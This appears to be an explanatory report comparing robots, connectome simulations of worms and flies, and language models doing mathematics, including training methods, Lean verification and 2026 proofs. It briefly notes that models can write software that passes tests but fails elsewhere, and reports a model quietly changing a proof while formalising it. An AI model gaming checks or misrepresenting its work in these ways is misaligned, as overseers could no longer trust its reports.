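Warehouse picking was the only one of these in regular commercial use. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm in an area closed to people, can pick up a book or a bag of sweets and calls for help when it cannot handle an item. Its surroundings change little, and each task is short.

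How well robots plug in cables depends heavily on the details of the task. One laboratory robot plugged in four types of rigid connector with 100 per cent success, and the Chinese battery maker CATL reported 99 per cent at human speed for connectors on flexible cables. In both cases, the robot could easily see and reach the socket, which is not true inside a PC. Robots were even further from assembling furniture. In the best demonstration, a robot held planks of a single type in place while a person put in all the screws.

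Laundry folding shows a trade-off between reliability and variety. DYNA Robotics' machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4 per cent success and no human help, and a commercial laundry used the company's robots to fold over 200,000 towels in three months. The robots that folded many kinds of clothes failed more often than those folding these uniform items. DYNA put the napkin robot's speed at 60 per cent of a person's. That figure assumes a person takes about a minute per napkin, since the robot averaged about one every 100 seconds.

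Slowness is less of a problem for a household robot, since it can work while its owner is out. The survey identifies transfer as the main obstacle, as did Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) a year earlier. The company tried to address this by training π0.5 on varied data from about 104 homes. In new homes, the robot did nearly as well as one trained in those same homes.

### Figure's trial in 30 homes

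In September 2026, Figure published a larger test of transfer. It rented 30 homes around San Francisco and took its humanoid, Figure 03, into each to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. The company had collected no data in these homes and checked that none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the training data for the tasks.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The robot had already learned all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. Each chore had its own version of the network, which stayed the same in all 30 homes. Staff scattered the toys and crumpled the towels in no fixed pattern. A trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole job: 13 to 15 toys in a basket, four towels folded and in a basket, or two pillows and a duvet in place. The robot had a minute for each toy and three minutes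 for each towel, and failed if a person had to step in for safety.

The new element was Index, a collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute to it each week and that it grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. To measure its effect, Figure trained a second network of the same design on the same chores, but without Index.

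| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All trials | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure reports the lower total as 9 per cent, but the counts come to 8.3 per cent. Either way, the difference is far too large to be chance, and because everything else stayed the same, it is good evidence that recordings of people can help a robot work in new places. It is weaker evidence about ordinary homes, because Figure chose the homes and chores and ran the trial itself, and a journalist who watched the videos thought the homes still looked like well-lit show flats.

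Competitors focused on the failures. Tony Zhao, who runs the rival company Sunday Robotics, argues in 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that robots must be reliable, as well as able to transfer their skills, to do useful work. Sunday's robot, Memo, successfully folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1 per cent).

Sunday counted single garments and Figure counted whole jobs, so their success rates can't be compared directly. If each of Figure's towels had the same independent chance of success, a 62 per cent rate for four towels would mean about 89 per cent for each one. The same assumption gives about 94 per cent for each toy. Sunday's rate would give 96 per cent for four garments in a row. Memo was still clearly more reliable, but it rolls on wheels, while Figure 03 also had to balance.

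### Results from December 2026

Sunday has since tested Memo with customers. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reports that the company placed it in 20 homes that autumn, with no extra training for any of them. Over several weeks it handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions and worked without remote control 99.8 per cent of the time. That figure does not measure how many garments it folded well, but it shows that a robot can do one chore in strangers' homes with very little help.

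In the same week, the French company Gobano Robotics announced that its robot had folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.5 per cent (Nikitas, 2026, *Γαλλικό ρομπότ διπλώνει πετσέτες 18 ώρες χωρίς ανθρώπινη βοήθεια*). Folding was still mostly a laboratory skill in February, but by the end of the year companies could buy a machine that folded and did little else.

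### What animals and small children still do better

Besides folding, a robot doing the laundry would have to carry the basket, sort the clothes, load and empty the machine, and hang things up to dry. The roboticist Wai-keung Fung wrote in The Conversation that no robot could reliably do the whole sequence as of October 2026.

A four-year-old in an unfamiliar house can climb the stairs, open a bedroom door, reach under the bed for a sock, feel that there is a toy car inside it and shake the car out. If the sock catches on something, the child pulls in another direction. No robot can reliably do tasks like this, where each step is easy but nobody has prepared the place, the objects or the order of events.

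Many animals without hands like ours can combine movement and contact in the same way. Nathaniel Hunt and colleagues (2021) trained wild squirrels to leap from flexible rods to a small perch. The squirrels had to balance the length of the jump against how far the rod would bend, and they adjusted to a new rod within a few attempts. They sometimes landed badly and swung round the perch, but none fell.

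The robot's body is probably not the main limitation. Tedrake pointed out that today's robots are "incredibly capable" when a person operates them by remote control. Using the same cameras, motors and grippers, a person can notice that something has gone wrong and try another way. The operator usually cannot feel what the robot is touching, so a lack of touch cannot fully explain the limitation.

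## The worm and the fly: attempts to reproduce a whole nervous system

Engineers built the robots described so far to do some of what animals do, mostly without regard to how an animal's neurons are connected. Some neuroscientists instead map every neuron and connection in a real nervous system and try to run this map, called a connectome, as a computer program. No program yet reproduces the full behaviour of even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

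### The worm since 1986

John White and colleagues published a map of the worm's wiring in 1986, after cutting worms into thin slices and following each neuron from slice to slice under an electron microscope. Discover's *We're This Close To Reverse Engineering A Nervous System* (2023) puts the number of connections at about 7,000. The map had a large gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. According to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011), early attempts to fill it were based on the assumption that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest.

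Even a complete wiring map leaves out much of what determines behaviour:

- **Sign.** Synapses that excite the receiving neuron may look the same as synapses that inhibit it.
- **Strength.** The number of synapses between two neurons is only a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other.
- **Other chemical signals.** Chemicals that spread beyond a synapse can affect neurons with no connection to the one that released them.
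- **Change.** A neuron may respond differently when the animal is hungry or has learned something.

Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B both directly and through neuron C. With the same wiring, A switches B on if all the connections are excitatory, but switches B off if C inhibits B strongly enough.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The responses differed from those predicted from the anatomy, and experiments with mutant worms showed that this was partly because signals also travelled outside the synapses.

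OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that joins simulated neurons to a soft body in fluid. The project's roadmap lists a combined simulation of 15 milliseconds of movement as an achievement. A real worm takes roughly two seconds to complete one crawling wave, so the simulation covered less than a hundredth of a wave.

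In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was planning a separate worm project, wrote of being "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Dalrymple gave up the project a year later. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) found the problem still open and attributed OpenWorm's slow progress to a lack of data. The wiring maps, gene activity data and recordings also come from different worms, which makes the data hard to combine.

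Newer models each cover part of the problem. BAAIWorm (2024) combines detailed simulated neurons with a three-dimensional body and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards food, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not of the whole nervous system. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (December 2025) models a core group of neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards. It stimulates each simulated neuron in turn to compare the effects with Randi's measurements.

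*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model trained on recordings to predict a worm's movements from its neural activity, and vice versa. Each recording captured only some of the neurons, so the researchers simplified the problem by treating each neuron as independent of the others once the behaviour is known. The model can therefore predict what a worm will do without representing how its neurons affect one another.

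### Turning a map of the fly's brain into a program

In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*).

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned an early version of the map, with 127,400 neurons, into a working model:

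1. They gave every neuron the same firing rule. Its voltage rests at −52 millivolts (mV), rises or falls with incoming signals and leaks back towards rest. If it reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires and the voltage returns to −52.
2. They gave every neuron a sign. Software had predicted from the pictures which chemical each neuron releases. Neurons that mostly release GABA or glutamate inhibit the neurons they connect to, and all others excite them.
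3. They set the weight of each connection to its number of synapses times 0.275 mV. This was the only number they adjusted, and they chose it so that sugar would strongly activate a neuron that moves the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.
4. They made selected sensory neurons fire and watched which other neurons followed.

If v is the voltage in millivolts, g the incoming signal and t the time in milliseconds, then between spikes

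20 dv/dt = g − (v + 52) and 5 dg/dt = −g

A spike that arrives through 100 excitatory synapses adds 27.5 mV to g. But g fades quickly and the voltage responds slowly, so the voltage rises by only about 4.3 mV, peaking about 9 milliseconds later, which is short of the 7 mV needed to fire. Two such spikes arriving together raise it by about 8.7 mV, enough to make the neuron fire.

One thread of an ordinary processor can simulate a second of activity in about five minutes, so computing power is not the main obstacle here.

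### How often the fly models were right

Shiu and colleagues first checked that the wiring mattered. Sugar activated the proboscis neuron in every simulation with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 with randomly shuffled weights.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 types would have no effect, but 4 did.

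Of the 164 predictions they tested, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. This figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy because most of the 106 types have no effect on the proboscis. Answering "no effect" for every type would have been right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the model. Excluding this experiment, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent.

Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Biologists had thought that taste neurons called Ir94e helped to attract flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both points. The team also tested the model on grooming, which had played no part in setting the weight. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model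 predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, much like neuron C in the example above. This may explain the weaker response, but nobody has yet tested the explanation in a fly.

The mistakes show that the map lacks information about how active neurons are at rest. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, whereas many real neurons fire all the time. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably by quieting another neuron that normally holds the response back. In the model that other neuron is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect.

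For vision, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used training to fill some of the gaps. They fixed the connections among 64 types of visual neuron to match the map, then set 734 unknown values by training the network to detect motion in videos. They did not train it on recordings from flies, but its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For example, it correctly predicted which cell types respond to movement in one direction. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, used wiring alone to predict that six other cell types respond to the angle of an edge, and left experimenters to test this.

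### Joining the brain to a body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. The Decoder covered it in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The brain was essentially Shiu's model. A handful of its neurons controlled when the body turned, walked, groomed or ate, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. The simulated eyes sent signals to the brain, but the company called these "decorative" because they hardly affected what the fly did.

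The 2024 map also leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, which contains the motor neurons for its legs and wings. Two newer maps include both brain and cord. One comes from a female fly and appeared in Nature in June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. The other comes from a male, and its release prompted many online videos in which fly brains seemed to play computer games. Mineault examined the programs behind the videos and found that most did not use the mapped wiring to connect sensing to movement. The one that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been trained on a single song and made little use of visual input.

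In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the female map in a simulated body without any training. They first tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven worked as they do in the animal. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of the target neuron's input synapses.

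One of the failures was the fly's emergency jump. The neuron that triggers it has only 13 ordinary synapses with the motor neurons for the jump, because in a real fly the signal passes mainly through direct electrical contacts that the map doesn't record. When the team added a connection equivalent to at least 104 synapses on each side, the motor neurons responded.

In the body, the simulated fly reached an average of 30.25 out of 32 sources of odour, or 95 per cent. After the team rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18 per cent. In both cases, a hand-written rule compared the odour on the left and right and turned the fly. The network supplied one number, which set how strongly the fly turned towards or away from the odour. Minnick and colleagues acknowledged that their tests did not show that the wiring computes the turn.

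Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt this experiment and took it apart. The table shows the average number of sources reached, out of 32:

| Network | Number supplied by the network | Number fixed at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Odour-learning cells removed | 2.7 | 24.8 |

With the hand-written rule switched off, the fly with the real wiring reached 1.9 food sources, no more than a fly walking at random. The rebuilt version scored well below the original and missed the target Muñoz Arias had set for a faithful copy, so it may differ in other ways. But Minnick's team had found much the same. When they fixed the number themselves, flies with shuffled or damaged networks reached most of the food.

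Muñoz Arias also ran both the male and female maps and labelled everything that came from outside the wiring:

| Behaviour | What the wiring produced | What Muñoz Arias added |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the proboscis to sugar | The whole response | Nothing |
| Resisting a push on a leg | The whole reflex, more weakly in the female | Nothing |
| Moving one leg rhythmically | A rhythm, but only in a version that used average firing rates instead of spikes | A steady command to walk |
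| Escaping an approaching object | A warning signal, in the male only | A detector that turned the signal into a decision to take off |
| Walking on six legs | Commands to walk and turn | A controller that coordinated the legs |
| Stable flight | Commands to turn, and to climb in the female | A trained flight controller |

Without help, the simulated fly could not stand, and in the air it tipped over within a quarter of a second. Some of these failures may come from the body model rather than the map. For example, the simulated body's rotation in flight slowed about four times as fast as a real fly's. The two maps also gave different results for several behaviours, sometimes because part of the female's visual system is poorly labelled and sometimes because the wiring really differs. With only one animal of each sex, nobody can tell whether the wiring differs between the sexes or only between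 these two flies.

### Matching what an animal does and copying how it does it

A program can reproduce a fly's behavior without copying its nervous system. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a simulated fly by Vaxenburg and colleagues that walks, flies and turns sharply much as real flies do. An ordinary trained neural network that doesn't use a map of a fly's brain controls it.

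A model that includes an animal's connectome does not necessarily reproduce its nervous system. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports an experiment in which a worm's wiring controlled a fly's body. A trained program translated the worm network's activity into leg movements, and the body walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training.

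In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the 2024 map to test whether the wiring contributes anything. They trained several networks in the same way and changed only the connections. On the sharpest turns, the network with the fly's wiring was off course by 8.3 degrees on average, against 13.6 for a rewired version and 13.9 for an ordinary network. The fly's wiring therefore seems to be a good starting point for learning to walk. But the map doesn't include the nerve cord, which turns brain signals into leg movements. A trained program did that job instead, so the network cannot be walking in quite the way a fly does.

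A simulation can also behave correctly for the wrong reason. Minnick and colleagues taught their simulated fly to avoid an odour by weakening certain connections whenever it received a punishment signal, as happens in real flies. The simulated fly learned to turn away from the odour, but it did so even if the punishment had come when no odour was present. In a real fly, 5 to 10 per cent of the cells that store odour memories respond to any one odour. In the model, 68 per cent responded, and most stayed active after the odour had gone, so the punishment weakened their connections in both cases. The model linked the punishment to the odour only after the team cut the strength of one class of connection to 15 per cent.

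A copy of a nervous system should therefore predict which neurons are active, what happens when an experimenter silences one, and how the animal behaves in situations not used to build the model. These tests are harder than producing a video of a walking fly. Shiu's model passes many of them for feeding and grooming, though it has no body and cannot learn. Vaxenburg's simulated fly moves well, but its internal units do not correspond to particular neurons in a real fly.

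A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to whether it can control a body or reproduce an animal's neural circuits. The ordinary network in Jin's comparison can make a simulated fly walk with about 800,000 connections between its main layers, while a fly's brain has 50 million synapses. Google's 22-billion-parameter image network of 2023 has more than 400 times as many parameters as a fly's brain has synapses, but it doesn't control a body or reproduce the circuits a fly uses to see.

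## Language and mathematics

Many animals communicate, but no other species seems to have a language with a grammar like ours, and none proves theorems. In the 1950s and 1960s AI researchers tried to give computers both abilities by writing the rules by hand, but their programs worked only in small domains. Neural networks trained on text have since gone much further. In November 2026 a mathematician working with one of them proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

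### Early programs for logic and conversation

The theorem-proving program of 1956 was the Logic Theorist, by Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw. It worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem that it could turn into that statement. It proved, for example, that "if p implies not-p, then not-p". It started with the axiom "if A or A, then A" and replaced A with not-p, which gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". In the system it used, "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", so it could complete the proof by rewriting "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p". The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the relevant chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic.

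ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT and described in 1966, held typed conversations, most famously in the role of a psychotherapist. It searched each sentence for keywords and rearranged the words around them. If someone typed "you hate me", it could match the pattern "you … me" and ask what made the person think it hated them, though it stored no information about what hating is. The word "mother" in "my mother sold a car" could trigger a request to say more about the family. Some people still confided in it, which dismayed Weizenbaum.

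SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd completed at MIT around 1970, connected words to objects. It controlled a simulated arm above a table with blocks, pyramids and a box. When Winograd told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box, SHRDLU identified the block that "it" referred to. It could also explain why it had moved something and learn a new word, such as "steeple", from a definition. But it read the exact position of every block from memory, so it did not have to perceive the blocks, a task at which real robots nearby failed.

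Terry Winograd could write down every relevant fact about the table of blocks in his program, but he couldn't do this for the world outside it. He gave the example "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Most readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, or the demonstrators if "feared violence" is changed to "advocated revolution". Grammar doesn't help them choose, so they have to know something about councils, permits and violence. Understanding the next sentence may require facts about a different subject. Hector Levesque later proposed a test made of such pairs. In a 2016 contest the best program scored 58 per cent, not far above chance. By 2019 a network trained on text scored about 90 per cent.

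### Learning to predict text

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, usually a word or part of one. The network takes in the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave the piece that actually came next a probability p, its error is

−ln p

Suppose the text is "She moved her queen" and the network is given the first three words. If it assigns "queen" a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61. Backpropagation then adjusts the parameters slightly to make "queen" more likely after words like these. If the probability rose to 0.25, the error would fall to 1.39. The trained model writes by picking a likely next piece of text, adding it to the text so far and repeating.

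A network can learn facts about councils and permits from its trillions of words of training text, without anyone having to list them. These facts help it predict the next word, so training favours parameters that capture them.

A model trained only in this way may answer a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Companies therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its answers, as OpenAI did before releasing ChatGPT in 2022.

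Models trained to predict text learned some skills better than others. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion parameters, could write news stories that people had trouble telling from real ones. It added two-digit numbers correctly but was right only about 9 per cent of the time with five-digit numbers.

### Practice on problems with checkable answers

From 2024, companies used reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that also trains walking robots, to make their models much better at mathematics and programming. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each one. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in the successful solutions.

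In a version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, each solution gets a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the size of the adjustment depends on

(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard. In a report published in January 2025, DeepSeek used this method to raise a model's score on a mathematics contest for strong American school students from 16 per cent to over 70 per cent. Without being shown how, the model began to write longer solutions and to go back and check its work.

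This works best when a program can check answers quickly and reliably, for example by comparing a number with the correct one or running a piece of software through a set of tests. AlphaZero had the same advantage in board games, where the rules determine the winner. But these checks are imperfect, because a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, or write software that passes the tests but fails in other cases.

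Mathematics has a stricter check. Lean is a programming language in which each step of a proof has to follow from definitions, axioms or earlier theorems, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Mathematicians have built a shared Lean library, Mathlib. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), later projects can reuse every definition and partial result in it, so the work gets easier as more people contribute. A model can attempt a Lean proof, read the error message and try again with no person involved.

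### From school problems to research

| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | GPT-3, with extra training | About a third of a set of primary-school word problems |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 92% of the same set |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Four of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, equal to a silver medal |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | 74% on the American school contest, against 12% for GPT-4o |
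| July 2025 | Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Five of six olympiad problems, equal to a gold medal |
| May 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture |
| September 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem |
| October 2026 | Unreleased OpenAI model | Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture |
| November 2026 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

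The two olympiad results differ more than the medals suggest. In 2024, people first translated the problems into Lean, and the programs took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, the models read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the students' time limit.

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours, but the unit-distance conjecture had been open since 1946. It concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős thought that this number could grow only very slightly faster than n, but it can grow faster than that. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published on 1 August, later reported ten more results on long-standing problems, from geometry to quantum complexity.

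### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

These equations describe a fluid of constant density, where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side is the sum of the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether the speed can become infinite in a finite time.

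The outside force, f, is the difficult part. One can put any swirl that gets infinitely fast into the equation and let f be whatever is left over. Normally that force becomes infinite too, so the example does not resolve the prize problem, which requires a force that stays smooth even while the speed grows without limit.

The official problem has four versions. A and B say that motion always stays smooth, in unlimited space or in a repeating pattern, and C and D say that it can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave these versions to separate groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and work on their own:

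1. On 1 September OpenAI's staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, along with some easier problems.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier ones in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without any outside force.
3. The staff moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
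4. They encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups.
5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof of version C, which also gave version D.
6. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin thread. It spins faster as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite. The large terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

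Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the agents' approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singular solutions out of an infinite series of ordinary ones. Each ordinary solution had a smooth force, but the sum of the forces was not smooth enough for the prize problem. The agents overcame that obstacle. People chose the problem, decided where to put the effort and passed ideas around, so the proof is evidence of what a very large supervised team of agents can do, rather than one unsupervised model.

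The work was expensive by a mathematician's standards. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion pieces of text generated across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The 130 billion generated for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at that price. Checking used to be expensive too. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimated that the Lean version cost $1 million to $2 million, about a tenth of the cost of the 132,800 hours of human work estimated for the same job.

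Credit for the result is disputed. The rumours concerned Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used several companies' models to solve related problems. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents benefited from that work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force.

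### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Lean establishes that a theorem is true, provided the Lean statement is the one mathematicians intended, but it does not establish that an accompanying article is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a school exercise, proving that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, although the original proof was still wrong.

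Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. For one estimate, the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean proof needs five. They say that the Lean proof cannot be used to confirm the written proof, but they do not say that the written proof is wrong. So the prize problem is settled, but people who want to learn from the article still have to check it themselves.

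The distinction mattered more in October, when OpenAI released several hundred results at once. Counts range from 372 results to 722 manuscripts, depending on what was counted. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results in computer science and nearby fields, notes that some lacked Lean proofs and that some of these "could have issues". The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and corrected 14 more, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Those 17 are about 2 per cent of the 722 manuscripts, but there had been only one day to look for mistakes.

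The Unique Games Conjecture did have a Lean proof. Subhash Khot made the conjecture in 2002, and it implies limits on how well any fast program can approximate the best solution to many problems. One such problem is to split the members of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. The standard method always finds a split with at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number of links. If the conjecture holds, guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which almost certainly means no fast program can do it.

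Three computer scientists at MIT had spent years on a related problem. When they heard rumours of OpenAI's proof, they rushed out a weaker result in three days (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026; Huxiu). In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that hardly anyone yet understood any of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, an expert on the Unique Games conjecture who is married to Aaronson, compared the paper to something written by a person "on psychedelics".

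### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula for estimating the number is off by only 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to, which for a trillion is a million. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which begins as the sum

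ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

and can be extended to nearly all complex numbers s. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge published a proof found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. No one could read that much in a day, but checking it did not require reading it. As Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, volunteers had to establish four things:

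- **The statement is right.** Experts had already checked Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **It proves that statement.** Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
- **Every step is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

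Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. One of the independent checkers checked everything in under 28 minutes. The communities declared full confidence in the proof the day after its release.

Few people had expected the proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. A panel of forecasters with good track records had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Clay problem by the end of the year. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and mathematicians were still checking it in late November.

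It is less clear why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge tried to write a readable version of the proof, but it passed 250,000 pages and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). From a very early look, Tao thought the proof drew on the full power of modern number theory and geometry, and expected it to take some time to understand (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

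Many mathematicians consider this a serious shortcoming, because they value famous problems largely for the ideas that come out of solving them. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a solution generated mainly by AI could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Weather forecasting does not depend on the answer. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether AI could "solve" mathematics in the way people say it has solved chess and Go. The comparison works for finding proofs of stated problems, and machines have now been the first to solve several of the best-known ones. It works less well for explanation, because a chess game ends at checkmate, but a mathematician who has a proof may still want to know why it works.

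The proof also counts against the claim that the hard problems have shifted to higher cognition. In the same month, language models controlling a simulated humanoid still could not load a washing machine.

### How long a task a model can finish

Research problems are a poor measure of progress because nobody knows in advance how hard they are. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses tasks that people have already done, mostly in software. It records how long each task takes a skilled person, then tests a model on it. The model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time.

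In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14½ hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. Even the lower bound would mean that the horizon had doubled about every four months over that year, though METR had changed some of the tasks between the two estimates.

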